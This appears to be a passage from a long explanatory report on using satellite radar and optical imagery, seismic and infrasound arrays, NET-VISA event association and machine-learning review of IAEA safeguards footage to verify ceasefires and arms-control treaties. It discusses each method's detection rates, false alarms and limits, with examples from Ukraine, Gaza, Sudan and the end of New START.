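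γ = |Σ S₁S₂*| ÷ √(Σ|S₁|² × Σ|S₂|²)

S₁ and S₂ are a pixel's values in the first and second image, as complex numbers that hold both strength and phase. The asterisk reverses the sign of the second phase, so the phase of each product S₁S₂* is the phase difference between the two images. For four pixels with equally strong echoes, γ is 1 if all four phases have shifted by 10°, because the products all point the same way. If the shifts are 10°, 100°, 190° and 280°, the products cancel out and γ is 0. Coherence stays high from one image to the next while a building is standing, and drops sharply when the building collapses.

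Snow, growing plants and building repairs also reduce coherence. Racek, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war*, try to distinguish destruction from these other causes without labelled examples. They calculate the coherence of each pair of consecutive images, taken 12 days apart, and the change in coherence from one pair to the next. For each pixel, they fit a smooth trend to these changes and measure how far each change departs from it, relative to that pixel's normal noise. From this they calculate a p-value, the probability that noise alone would have produced a drop at least that large.

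A building usually covers several pixels, so the method combines their p-values with a harmonic mean, in which the smallest values count most. If three pixels of equal weight have p-values of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.5, the ordinary average is about 0.33 but the harmonic mean is about 0.003, so the collapse of one wing is enough to flag the whole building. The method needs at least eight images from before the destruction but only one from after it, whereas Ballinger's test used two months of later images.

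Racek and colleagues first tried the method on the explosion in the port of Beirut on 4 August 2020. It found 21 of the 22 port buildings known to have been completely destroyed. With the same threshold, it found only 43% of the 93 buildings that UN analysts had marked as destroyed in central Mariupol. Choosing the best threshold for Mariupol raised this to 62%. The large buildings in the port were probably easy to classify.

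In Gaza, the method estimated that 4.3% of buildings had been destroyed by late November 2023, close to UNOSAT's 4.4%. The gap was wider by the end of March 2024, with estimates of 10.7% from the method and 15.4% from UNOSAT.

For a ceasefire monitor, the method's performance in quiet periods matters more. In Beirut, it wrongly flagged about 11 of 6,915 buildings in an average 12-day period without an explosion, some of them probably because of rebuilding. In Gaza before the war, it flagged 0.021% of 172,916 buildings, or about 36. These rates are very low, but a monitor using the method in Gaza during a mostly respected ceasefire could still expect about 36 false alarms every 12 days, perhaps alongside one or two real strikes. Racek and colleagues advise against using it to look for a few destroyed buildings spread over a wide area, which is what such a monitor would have to do. They recommend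 it for rapid surveys of heavy destruction and for deciding where to buy sharper images, which cost roughly $25 to $50 per square kilometre, or $9,125 to $18,250 to cover the Gaza Strip once.

### Detecting fires in Sudan within about a day

Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023, and fires often follow their air strikes, shelling and looting. Atwal and colleagues used PlanetScope images in four bands (red, green, blue and near-infrared) to find active fires and burn scars.

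Their program is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the image from it. To do this well, it has to capture the important features of the scene and ignore much of the noise. They trained it on 233 satellite scenes of floods, fires, landslides and other disasters, with no labels and no images of Sudan. To look for fires, they cut images from before and after an incident into tiles about 96 m across. The network turns each tile into 128 numbers, and the software flags places where the before and after lists differ too much.

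Atwal and colleagues tested this on five known fires from April and May 2024, which resulted from an air strike on Gandahar Market in Omdurman, fighting in the city of El Fasher, and attacks on three nearby villages. At least three analysts labelled each scene. IR-MAD, a statistical technique that compares the pixels directly, performed best overall of the three older methods used for comparison.

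| Site | Detection rate, new method | Precision, new method | Detection rate, IR-MAD | Precision, IR-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandahar Market | 75% | 68% | 59% | 66% |
| El Fasher | 66% | 62% | 50% | 56% |
| Muqrin | 82% | 79% | 70% | 64% |
| Jaranga | 64% | 60% | 48% | 54% |
| Sarafaya | 83% | 80% | 66% | 72% |

The new method beat IR-MAD at every site. El Fasher was one of the hardest because earlier fires had already blackened much of the city, and the software misclassified old burns and dark debris as new damage. It also missed fires smaller than a pixel. Images with eight bands slightly improved the results at most sites but made them slightly worse in El Fasher.

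Results can be ready 24 to 30 hours after the satellite takes the picture. Most of the delay is the 18 to 20 hour wait for the image, and the analysis takes only a few hours. Clouds can make the wait much longer.

These scores come from places already known to have had a fire. Atwal and colleagues chose incidents with a clear image within 24 hours, and they intend the system for checking reports, not for discovering attacks. The test doesn't show how many false alarms the software would raise if it scanned all of Darfur every morning. But if a villager phones a monitor to report that soldiers have burned the market, the software can help confirm by the next day that something burned there.

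### Looking for guns, trenches and craters

Researchers have published far fewer results on finding military vehicles, trenches or guns in satellite images of real wars than on finding damaged buildings. Armies that find military targets well have little reason to publish their scores. Published studies often use rather easy tests.

MSTAR is a widely used American set of radar images of military vehicles, taken from an aircraft in the 1990s. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes a test on it with 11 kinds of target, including a self-propelled howitzer, two types of tank and a bulldozer, each represented by a single object. For the howitzer, the program trains on 299 images and then has to recognise 274 more of the same vehicle, taken from an angle two degrees lower. A high score on this test would be weak evidence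 that the program could find a different howitzer under a camouflage net.

Shell craters are easier to find than military vehicles, which crews can move or hide in woods. Researchers at the University of Maryland trained a neural network to find craters in images with pixels smaller than a metre. For craters larger than 60 square metres, or nearly 9 m across, it reached an F-score of 0.80. This score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of craters the network found with the share of its detections that were correct. The team has since mapped about 2.5 million craters along an 800 km arc of Ukraine to help demining organisations decide where to start.

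People still have to supply the labelled examples for this kind of work. Volunteers marked the craters in the images of fields around Bakhmut used in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine* (2026), and researchers then checked the marks.

Trenches also show up well in satellite images. Africk's *Russian field fortifications in Ukraine* maps many of Russia's defensive lines from free and commercial images. He warns that the map is incomplete, does not distinguish trenches from barriers, and includes positions that no soldiers occupy. An empty trench can look identical to an occupied one, so a monitor may not be able to tell from the images whether troops have withdrawn.

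### Moving a model to a new region

Software that works well on the images it learned from often does badly on images of other places. Roofs, soils, streets and seasons differ, and a program may have learned to rely on details that don't help in the new place. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that even modern programs for finding objects in aerial images lose accuracy when researchers use them on a new region.

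Gapp, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fine-Tuning For Building Damage Assessment with High-Resolution Optical Satellite Imagery*, measured how much a model's score can drop when it moves from natural disasters to Ukraine. They trained a leading model for grading building damage on images of natural disasters, mostly in the United States, plus artificial images. On disaster images held out from training, it scored about 0.79 on a scale that combines finding buildings with grading their damage. In six areas of Ukraine, it scored between 0.30 and 0.48. It still found the buildings fairly well but often got the damage wrong.

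Further training on five of the Ukrainian areas raised the model's score in the sixth to between 0.41 and 0.67, depending on which area was left out. In Mariupol, 12 labelled buildings from the city for each grade of damage also raised the score, from 0.31 to 0.58. Labelling them would take about half an hour.

Accuracy can also drop from one city to another in the same country. Ballinger cites an earlier neural network for Syria that reached an AUC of 0.87 in Raqqa when its training included images of that city. When trained only on Aleppo, it scored 0.58 in Raqqa, not much better than guessing.

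A ceasefire mission would therefore have to label examples from its own area and test the software there before relying on any alarm. This is quite feasible for building damage, because the war will already have left plenty of examples. It is harder for hidden guns, because the mission can label only those that have been found.

### From maps of war to a ceasefire mechanism

Satellite mapping of wars is already routine, but people still do much of it. Journalists, aid agencies and researchers widely use UNOSAT's damage assessments, and Gapp and colleagues report that UNOSAT still labels damage mainly by hand. One person can grade at most about 100 buildings an hour. For Ukraine, Dietrich and colleagues combined 29 UNOSAT assessments containing 16,548 marks of damage.

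Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab has published reports on arson and bombardment around El Fasher, Sudan. Atwal and colleagues used two of these reports to cross-check the fires they had detected.

News organisations and academic groups have moved further towards automation. *The Economist* used Ballinger's method to map damage across Ukraine. beSpacific's *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark* reports that the investigative group Bellingcat released a version of the method for Iran and the Gulf in 2026, while commercial suppliers were restricting their images. A researcher writing for NIDS, Japan's defence research institute, also tried the method on Iran. He cautions that it has to be combined with other kinds of information, and that someone who knows the region has to decide where to look.

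Conflict Ecology's *Building Damage Assessment Portal* (2026) uses radar coherence to map damage in Iran and Lebanon. In Lebanon it found 2,154 damaged buildings out of about 2.49 million between 28 February and 4 April, according to Dezeen's *Conflict Ecology uses synthetic aperture radar to analyse building damage in Lebanon*. The assessment covers each country from 28 February until its ceasefire, so it does not show whether the parties kept the ceasefire afterwards.

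The figures from these projects depend heavily on what each counts as damage. For Gaza, *Time-series satellite remote sensing reveals gradually increasing war damage* estimated that fighting had damaged 58% of buildings by 2 March 2024. That total includes slight damage, and only about 15% were destroyed. UNOSAT's figure for destroyed buildings at the end of February was about 14%, and the method of Racek and colleagues gave about 10% a few days later. If two armies agreed to limit "damage" without defining it, each could cite a credible map to support its own claims.

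Satellite images are used much less often inside an agreed ceasefire mechanism. The clearest case is the OSCE mission in Ukraine, whose analysts interpreted the images by eye. There seems to be no public record of a ceasefire body acting on an alarm that software raised from a satellite image. The groups described above all chose their own subjects and methods and didn't need the warring parties' consent, but the parties have no obligation to accept their findings.

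### Why an image rarely settles an incident

In the example of the two armies on the river, radar software might flag a building in the southern village. A shell may have hit it, the owner may have pulled it down, or it may have collapsed from damage it suffered before the ceasefire. Even if a shell did hit it, the monitor has to check what the agreement forbids and when the agreement took effect.

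An image also rarely shows who fired. It can show a crater or a burned roof, but the gun may have been 15 km away and moved before the satellite passed over. Atwal and colleagues explicitly exclude the cause of fires from their study. They attribute the strike on Gandahar Market to the Sudanese army based on reports, not on the software's analysis of the images.

Satellites can also take days to capture the damage. If a single radar satellite passes on 1 and 13 June and the shell lands on 2 June, the first image that could show the damage comes 11 days later, and it can't show on which day between the two passes the shell landed. A second satellite cuts the gap between images to six days, and daily optical images cut it to one if the sky is clear. Even that would be too slow for the southern commander, who has to decide within hours whether to fire back.

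Satellites are better suited to questions that don't depend on exact timing, such as whether a base is growing, whether a new trench has appeared, or whether a village that patrols cannot reach is still standing. Ballinger suggests using cheap radar alarms to "tip and cue" closer checks, so that analysts order a high-resolution image or send a survey team only where something seems to have changed. To establish the minute a shell landed, a monitor needs an instrument that was already recording nearby.

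## Locating explosions by seismic and sound waves

When a shell lands, it shakes the ground, and seismometers, which measure ground motion, can record the shaking from many kilometres away. They run day and night in any weather, whereas a satellite has to pass over at the right moment. A group of seismometers can time an explosion to within a second. Armies in the First World War had already used sound to locate enemy guns.

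### Finding direction and distance

An explosion at ground level sends waves through the rock and the air. P-waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel and are the fastest, at up to about 8 km per second. S-waves shake the rock from side to side and travel at a little more than half that speed. Sound travels through the air at about 0.34 km per second. Some of it is infrasound, which is too low for people to hear, but instruments called microbarometers can record it as tiny changes in air pressure.

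The time between the arrivals of the P-wave and the S-wave gives the distance to the explosion, much as the delay between lightning and thunder gives the distance to a storm. To find the direction, seismologists use an array, a group of seismometers spread over several kilometres, and compare when the same wave reaches each one.

Suppose a shell lands in the southern village from the earlier example of the two armies on the river. The array has one seismometer at point A, a second at B, 2 km east of A, and a third at C, 2 km north of A. In the local rock, P-waves travel at 6 km per second and S-waves at 3.5.

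The P-wave reaches B 0.29 seconds before A, and C 0.17 seconds before A, so it came from somewhere to the north-east. The two delays give the exact bearing θ, measured clockwise from north:

tan θ = 0.29 ÷ 0.17, so θ ≈ 60°

The S-wave reaches A 5 seconds after the P-wave, which gives the distance d:

d = 5 ÷ (1/3.5 − 1/6) ≈ 42 km

A P-wave takes 7 seconds to cover 42 km, so the shell landed 7 seconds before the first wave reached A. If the sound also reaches the array, it will arrive about two minutes after the explosion, and analysts can use it to check the result. If an analyst misjudges the gap between the waves by half a second, the estimated distance changes by about 4 km, which could put the explosion in a different village. More seismometers help average out such errors.

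### Explosions around Kyiv in 2022

Ukraine operates an array of 24 seismometers near the town of Malyn, about 100 km north-west of Kyiv. The array is about 27 km across and designed to detect nuclear tests more than 3,300 km away. In *Identifying attacks in the Russia–Ukraine conflict using seismic array data*, Dando, Goertz-Allmann and colleagues (2023) used it to find shells, bombs and missiles landing nearby. Most of the researchers work at NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute that specialises in monitoring nuclear tests, and one works at the Ukrainian centre that runs the array.

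The simple calculation above treats the wave as a straight front crossing the array, which doesn't work when the explosion is close to such a wide array. The NORSAR software, which uses no machine learning, instead tests every point on a map grid with 1 km spacing. For each seismometer, it divides the average strength of the signal over 0.3 seconds by the average over 3 seconds, a ratio that jumps when a wave arrives. It also has a table of how long P-waves and S-waves take to travel from each grid point to each seismometer. For every grid point and every moment, it shifts the 24 records by these travel times and adds them up. If a shell landed there at that moment, the jumps line up and the total is high. The software raises an alarm when the total exceeds a fixed threshold.

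Between 24 February and 3 November 2022, the team found 1,282 explosions in an area of about 300 by 222 km. The explosions averaged 29 a day until the end of March and peaked at 64 on 7 March. On 1 April, the day before Russia's reported withdrawal from the Kyiv region, there were only two.

Dando and colleagues compared their list with Liveuamap, a website that uses AI to gather news reports of attacks and people to check them. On all but three days in the busiest period, February and March, the array found more explosions than the website reported attacks. One news report can describe a barrage of many shells, so the press didn't necessarily miss all the extra explosions.

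A missile strike on Malyn's railway station on 20 May provides a better check, because the crater shows exactly where a missile landed. The software recorded three explosions within 24 seconds, almost four hours before the mayor announced the attack. Its automatic location was 1.4 km from the crater. When analysts studied the signals by hand, they got within 100 m. In general, the team estimates the automatic method's error at less than 5 km and one second for explosions within 100 km of the array.

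People also had to remove many false alarms. The team went through all the recordings from three days by hand to find what the software had missed. The table gives the software's results before any filtering, at the threshold where it detected the most real explosions on 7 March and 20 May. A somewhat higher threshold would have given fewer false alarms on 3 February.

| Day in 2022 | What was happening | Real explosions | Found by the software | False alarms |
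|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Quarry blasting before the invasion | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 March | Heaviest fighting | 74 | 70 | 97 |
| 20 May | A few targeted attacks | 15 | 12 | About 320 |

On 20 May, most false alarms probably came from mining in Belarus, which the software wrongly placed inside the search area. A higher threshold would have removed many of them, but also many real attacks. The team instead deleted every alarm located in Belarus or within the array and checked the rest by eye. A ceasefire monitor would have many days like 20 May, so it would need people to check the alarms too. It could also combine the array with other sensors.

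### Weapon type and the question of who fired

The strength of the waves gives a rough idea of the size of an explosion. Dando and colleagues calculated a magnitude M for each one and converted it into a weight of explosive W, in kilograms of TNT. For their upper estimate they used a formula based on land explosions of known size:

M = 0.8834 log₁₀W − 1.4221

Because the scale is logarithmic, small errors in M become large errors in W. The automatic magnitudes agreed with manual checks to within about 0.3, which is enough to change W by a factor of 2.2. The choice of formula affects W even more. For an air strike on Chernihiv on 10 March, the largest military explosion detected, the estimates range from 352 to 3,083 kg. A Russian Iskander missile carries about 700 kg. For the smallest explosions, the estimates range from 0.03 to 9 kg, which includes the 7.65 kg in a common Russian howitzer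 shell. The method can therefore tell a large missile from an artillery shell, but not one calibre of shell from another.

An explosion's size alone also cannot distinguish an attack from industrial blasting, since the largest explosions on the list came from mines and quarries. The team found 53 explosions in the weeks before the invasion, all in daytime, and attributed them to mining and quarrying.

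Seismic waves are even less useful for identifying who fired. At these distances, only a shell's impact is likely to shake the ground enough to register, so the array locates the point of impact, not the gun. In the river example, the southern commander could learn from the array when and where the shell landed, but not who fired it. Infrasound can carry a gun's muzzle blast as well as the impact, but the Malyn study did not use it to trace guns.

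Even so, knowing that an explosion occurred can be valuable. When the Kakhovka Dam in southern Ukraine collapsed in June 2023, some people suggested that poor maintenance was to blame. Brumfiel (2023), in *Seismic stations detected explosion at Ukrainian dam around the time it collapsed*, reported that stations in Ukraine and Romania had recorded an apparent explosion there that morning. The recordings made an accident caused by neglect much less likely, but they could not show who had planted the explosives.

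### A seismic network for a ceasefire

In October 2025 the European Leadership Network, a group of current and former European officials, published a proposal to use these methods in a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. *Widening the ceasefire toolkit* (Dando, Egeland and Schutte, 2025) suggests a seismic and infrasound network as a basic layer of coverage for the whole conflict zone, including areas far behind the front. The network could alert Moscow and Kyiv to a local flare-up before it spread, save monitors some dangerous trips to inspect craters, and back up cameras and drones. Two of the three authors work at NORSAR, so they have a professional interest in the method, but they are open about its limits.

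Existing stations cover the north and west of Ukraine much better than the south and east, where most of the front is. Besides Malyn, the nuclear test-ban network has stations in Romania, Czechia and western and southern Russia. The proposal would add stations along the southern and eastern front. A good seismometer costs about $20,000, a good infrasound instrument about $10,000, and a simple instrument as little as $600. Installation could take only months.

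At those prices, the seismometers for another array like Malyn's would cost $480,000. If each array covered 100 km in either direction, six could cover the 1,100 km line of contact for about $2.9 million. This very rough figure excludes construction, power, communications and staff, and arrays set well back from the front would each cover less of the line. But it is far below the €26 million or more that the OSCE committed in 2018 to two years of drone contracts.

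Seismometers are harder to attack than drones or cameras because monitors can put them in pits, basements or bunkers far from the fighting. By contrast, the acoustic sensors that the OSCE tried in Ukraine detected sounds in the range of human hearing and had to be placed close to the contact line. The OSCE stopped using them in 2020.

Monitors lose the ability to detect small weapons when they move further away. Seismometers cannot pick up rifle or machine-gun fire at these ranges. According to Dando, Egeland and Schutte, the existing stations in north-western Ukraine also generally miss hand grenades, light mortars and projectiles from handheld launchers. They would probably also miss a grenade dropped on a trench by a quadcopter. A denser network could detect smaller explosions, but it would cost more and some of its sensors would have to be nearer the front.

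For shorter distances, the proposal includes distributed acoustic sensing, which turns an ordinary fibre-optic cable into a line of sensors. A device at one end sends pulses of light down the cable and measures how vibrations change the light that scatters back. The cable can detect vehicles and even footsteps, so monitors could lay one around a store of heavy weapons to know when anything enters or leaves. The technique is newer and less proven than seismic arrays.

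Each side in a ceasefire might want the monitor's stations on its own territory. Under a ban on nuclear tests, the stations most likely to detect a state's secret test are on its own soil, and some states have been accused of closing stations for "maintenance" to hide experiments. Dando, Egeland and Schutte argue that a ceasefire reverses this incentive. Shells fired from the north land in the south, so the southern stations are the most likely to detect them, and the south has good reason to keep those stations working.

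This argument is persuasive about switching stations off, but less so about other kinds of tampering. The south could alter the recordings to make a minor incident look like a bombardment. It could also stage an attack on itself, a risk noted in the proposal. The north would accept the southern stations' data only if it were confident that nobody had changed it.

### The nuclear test ban's shared network

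The Malyn array belongs to the International Monitoring System, the most developed example of rival states sharing sensors. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. According to New Era's *Floyd reappointed as CTBTO executive secretary*, 187 states have signed the treaty and 178 have ratified it, but it cannot enter into force until nine more states named in the treaty ratify it. A preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO, already runs the monitoring network.

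By the end of 2025, 293 of the 321 planned stations had met the CTBTO's technical standards, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). China, Russia and the United States all host some of them. Seismometers detect underground explosions, underwater microphones detect explosions at sea, and microbarometers detect explosions in the air. Other stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

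The stations send raw data almost immediately to the commission's data centre in Vienna, which analyses them and sends both the raw data and its findings to the signatory states. A government that distrusts the analysis can therefore repeat it if it has the experts. The commission supplies software and training for this, and 17 states have set up or revived national data centres since 2022. The Vienna centre reports events and leaves governments to assess what they mean.

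In an October 2025 statement, CTBTO (2025), the head of the commission said that the network had detected all six declared nuclear tests of this century and would detect any nuclear test explosion anywhere. North Korea carried out and announced all six, so detecting them is weak evidence that the network would detect a very small test that a state was trying to conceal.

### How NET-VISA decides that something happened

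Software at the data centre has to work out which signals from stations thousands of kilometres apart came from the same earthquake or explosion. It produces three automatic lists of events, the first within an hour and the last within six. Analysts then review the last list, deleting false events, correcting others and adding any the software missed.

For more than twenty years, a program called Global Association grouped the signals into events. It tries combinations of signals at points across the globe and keeps those whose times and directions fit together. But it ignores stations that recorded nothing, so it can combine unrelated signals into an event that a nearby station should have picked up but didn't.

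NET-VISA, first proposed in 2009, takes the silent stations into account. It uses Bayesian inference, which updates the odds of a hypothesis with each piece of evidence. The following example is simplified and uses invented numbers.

Suppose the odds are 1 to 100 that an explosion of a certain size happened at a certain place and time, and three stations each recorded a signal that would fit. An explosion would produce such a signal at each station 80% of the time, and background noise would produce one 10% of the time, so each signal multiplies the odds by 8. Together they raise the odds to 8 × 8 × 8 ÷ 100, or about 5 to 1 in favour of an explosion. But a fourth station recorded nothing, which would happen only 5% of the time if there had been an explosion and 90% of the time if there had been only noise. This multiplies the odds by 0.05 ÷ 0.9, which lowers them to about 0.3 to 1, so NET-VISA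 would drop the event.

The real program also considers the strength and direction of each signal, and learns its probabilities mostly from events that analysts have confirmed. Because it also learns where earthquakes usually happen, reviewers asked whether it might dismiss a nuclear test in a place with no history of them. The designers gave every place on Earth some chance of an event, and in practice strong signals outweigh an unusual location. North Korea's 2013 test received an overall score of 821.5, which its location lowered by only 12.7.

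Between July 2018 and July 2019, the data centre ran both programs on the same signals. NET-VISA missed 14% of the events in the analysts' final bulletin, while Global Association missed 30%. NET-VISA did only slightly better on false events. Of the events it reported, 53% did not appear in the final bulletin, compared with 56% for Global Association, although some of these were real events too small to qualify.

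From January 2018, analysts also checked NET-VISA's extra events after finishing the older program's list. Over the next 1,200 days or so, they confirmed about seven more events a day than in the 1,200 days before, an increase of 4.6%.

*Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association*, which used a Chinese earthquake bulletin as one of its references, found that NET-VISA was generally better than the older program but missed some events the older program had found. NET-VISA also proposed some events that did not meet the commission's agreed definition of an event, which requires, among other things, signals at a minimum number of main stations. Applying the definition reduced its performance by 5%, according to *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments* (2023).

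In 2025 a working group of the commission's member states approved NET-VISA's list as the new starting point for the analysts' review, 16 years after the first proposal. The approved version uses probabilities learned from a long period of data, whereas earlier versions relearned many of theirs every week from the previous 60 days. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes learning the probabilities from five to ten years of data and keeping them fixed for at least a year, so that the program treats similar signals consistently.

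### Newer machine learning

NET-VISA works from signals that simpler software has already detected, so it cannot recover a faint signal that the software missed. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Russell, 2017) describes a successor, SIGVISA, that models the raw recordings directly, but the commission has not adopted it. For conflict zones, *Seismic and infrasound monitoring* (Brissaud, Myklebust and colleagues, 2023) proposes a machine-learning detector for both ground and sound waves and compares it with NORSAR's earlier method on the Malyn data.

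The commission has not decided what role deep learning should have. At its conference session *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and High-Performance Computing* (2025) in September 2025, how such methods could support its work was still a question.

Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), from Tel Aviv University and Israel's national data centre, used machine learning for a narrower task, sorting real events from false ones before analysts see them. Their paper, *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, covers 587,407 events from the first automatic list between 2013 and 2023. Only about 42% matched an event that the analysts had confirmed.

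For each possible event, the program uses the physics of seismic waves to calculate which stations should have detected it, when, and how strongly. It scores how well the recordings match these predictions, with a separate score for the stations that detected nothing. A logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted scores, turns these into a probability that the event is real. An analyst can look at the scores to see why an event received a low probability.

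The program rejected 59% of the false events at a threshold that kept 95% of the real ones. The same kind of formula rejected only 30% without the scores for fit. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to interpret, rejected 72% using all the scores and the raw pattern of detections.

The test year contained about 169 events a day. If the mix of real and false events was the same as in the whole dataset, the simpler program would have spared analysts about 58 false events a day but also rejected three or four real ones. That might be acceptable for deciding which events to review first, but deleting the rejected events unseen would be risky because a small nuclear test could be among them.

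Cohen and colleagues deliberately left an event's location out of the final formula, even though it might have helped predict which events were false. A state that knew the program tended to dismiss events in a certain desert would know where to hide a test.

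## Machine learning in the verification of arms treaties

Nuclear safeguards are one area of arms control where inspectors already use machine learning on real data. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards to check whether states are diverting nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Inspectors visit a plant, measure the material and compare it with the operator's accounts. Between visits, cameras watch the places where material could leave, such as the pond where spent fuel cools, so that inspectors don't have to recheck everything on the next visit.

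### Reviewing surveillance footage

Inspectors have to review the footage that nuclear safeguards cameras record. *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review* (Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira, 2022) puts the number of cameras in the hundreds and notes that more and more plants need the review done in near real time. In the European Union, inspectors from Euratom, the EU's nuclear safeguards body, review thousands of hours of footage in Luxembourg.

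Inspectors usually rely on motion detection, which compares successive images and marks those that differ. It cannot tell a crane lifting a cask of spent fuel from a worker walking past, so inspectors still have to look at many irrelevant images. A classifier can learn to detect the cask.

The IAEA and Euratom began by replacing their old review program with one to which machine learning could be added. According to *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, IAEA inspectors' feedback in acceptance tests indicated that the new program would cut review time significantly even without machine learning.

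*Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*, published in 2021, describes an early test of machine learning in which a program trained on about 1,900 images achieved a mean average precision of 92.9% on 475 others chosen at random. This measure is based on the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, so it covers every possible threshold. A perfect detector scores 100%, but a score of 92.9% does not mean that the program missed 7% of the objects. The test was also fairly easy if the test images came from the same cameras as the training images.

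IAEA staff then built a system for a particularly tedious job, reviewing how CANDU power plants, a Canadian design, move spent fuel from ponds to dry storage. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Cameras at the plant send images to the agency, where neural networks search them for casks. The review software flags the events the networks find and lists them in a report template. An inspector then decides what each event was. In tests, the networks were far more accurate than motion detection.

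That system was still being tested in 2024, whereas Euratom inspectors are now rolling out a similar tool across the EU. In one comparison, the Euratom tool reduced the number of events needing close manual review over six months from 700 to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The centre, which is the European Commission's research service, developed the tool with the inspectors, who train each model on a small amount of data and then test it at length.

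The 98% figure measures work saved, not accuracy. A program that picked 11 of the 700 events at random would save as much work. The Joint Research Centre says that the tool still finds everything that matters, but does not report how many real events its tests included or how many, if any, the tool missed.

In safeguards, missing an event is worse than raising a false alarm, because an inspector can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, while a missed cask could contain plutonium. A presenter at an IAEA technical meeting therefore said that surveillance software needs to penalise misses. Developers can do this during training by counting a missed cask as, for example, 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which makes the program more likely to flag doubtful cases.

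This helps only with events like those in the training images. A state stealing fuel might avoid the usual cask and route, and a program trained to recognise routine transfers could miss an unusual one. The team that ran the 2021 test had begun exploring unsupervised learning, which needs no labelled examples and might detect anything unusual. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a report on a workshop with 30 outside experts, suggests trying models that handle both images and text to detect unexpected movements.

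The same report says that AI already makes reviewing footage more efficient but cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. The conditions here are also unusually good for AI, because the cameras don't move, the casks look much alike, and the host has agreed to the cameras.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Cameras cannot help with a plant or missile base that a state has kept secret. Analysts look for those in satellite images, and people have made the best-known discoveries. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) recounts how researchers using open sources found 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. Silos are hard to hide during construction. The hole for an American Minuteman missile was about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres wide, so digging it left some 1,100 cubic metres of earth to pile up nearby. Silo designs differ little from country to country.

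Automation is attractive because the area to search is so large. According to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), commercial satellites photograph millions of square kilometres in sharp detail every day, while an analyst can review only about 100 square kilometres a day. At that rate, one person would need about 260 years to look at the whole of China once.

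A program that divided China into 9.6 million squares of one square kilometre and wrongly flagged one empty square in a thousand would raise about 9,600 false alarms, far more than the number of silos. But one analyst could check those squares in a little over three months. A search for hidden sites can tolerate many more false alarms than a ceasefire monitor can, because a person checks each alarm before anyone is accused.

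The number of sites the program misses matters more, but there are too few known sites to measure this well. If analysts knew of ten uranium enrichment plants and kept two of them for testing, the measured detection rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The 320 Chinese silos provide more examples, but they are all in three fields that China was building at about the same time. A program trained on them might learn to recognise a construction site in a desert and miss a silo in the mountains, where China has also built some.

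Weapons factories are even harder to identify. Programs have long been able to find simple objects such as ships, aircraft and railcars, but the Stanford researchers said in April 2024 that no automatic method could tell whether a site was making nuclear weapons. The visible signs are faint, differ from one plant to the next, and are often hidden on purpose.

Heat may provide another clue, since a running reactor gives off a great deal of it. The first commercial satellite to take sharp thermal images was launched in the summer of 2023, and the Stanford team had analysts and students compare its images with ordinary photographs and open-source information. They concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating. The finding was useful, but it came from human analysis of a known reactor. Heat can also show only that a reactor is running, not what the state will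 do with its fuel.

The IAEA workshop report suggests two ways around the shortage of examples. One is to generate artificial images, and the other is to adapt large models already trained on other images, which need only a few labelled examples. Both need testing on real sites; the damage-grading model that did badly in Ukraine was trained partly on artificial images. The report therefore recommends that the agency build its own benchmarks for satellite imagery, which would at least show how a model performs on the kinds of site inspectors care about.

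### What ended with New START

The expiry of New START in February 2026 removed the last legal limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The treaty had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*. The treaty also set up a joint commission. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, told the Council on Foreign Relations that all such treaties between the two countries had had one.

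No binding agreement has replaced New START. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year, without verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. President Trump wants a new treaty, and American officials want it to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and address China's growing arsenal. China said in February that it would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage.

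Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), though Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. They gave no date for the dialogue, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported.

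Each side therefore has to judge the other's restraint with its own satellites and other intelligence. The last years of the treaty give some idea of how well this works, because Russia had already suspended its participation. American reports from that period found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, but American intelligence could not rule out a small violation. The report for 2024 said that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number.

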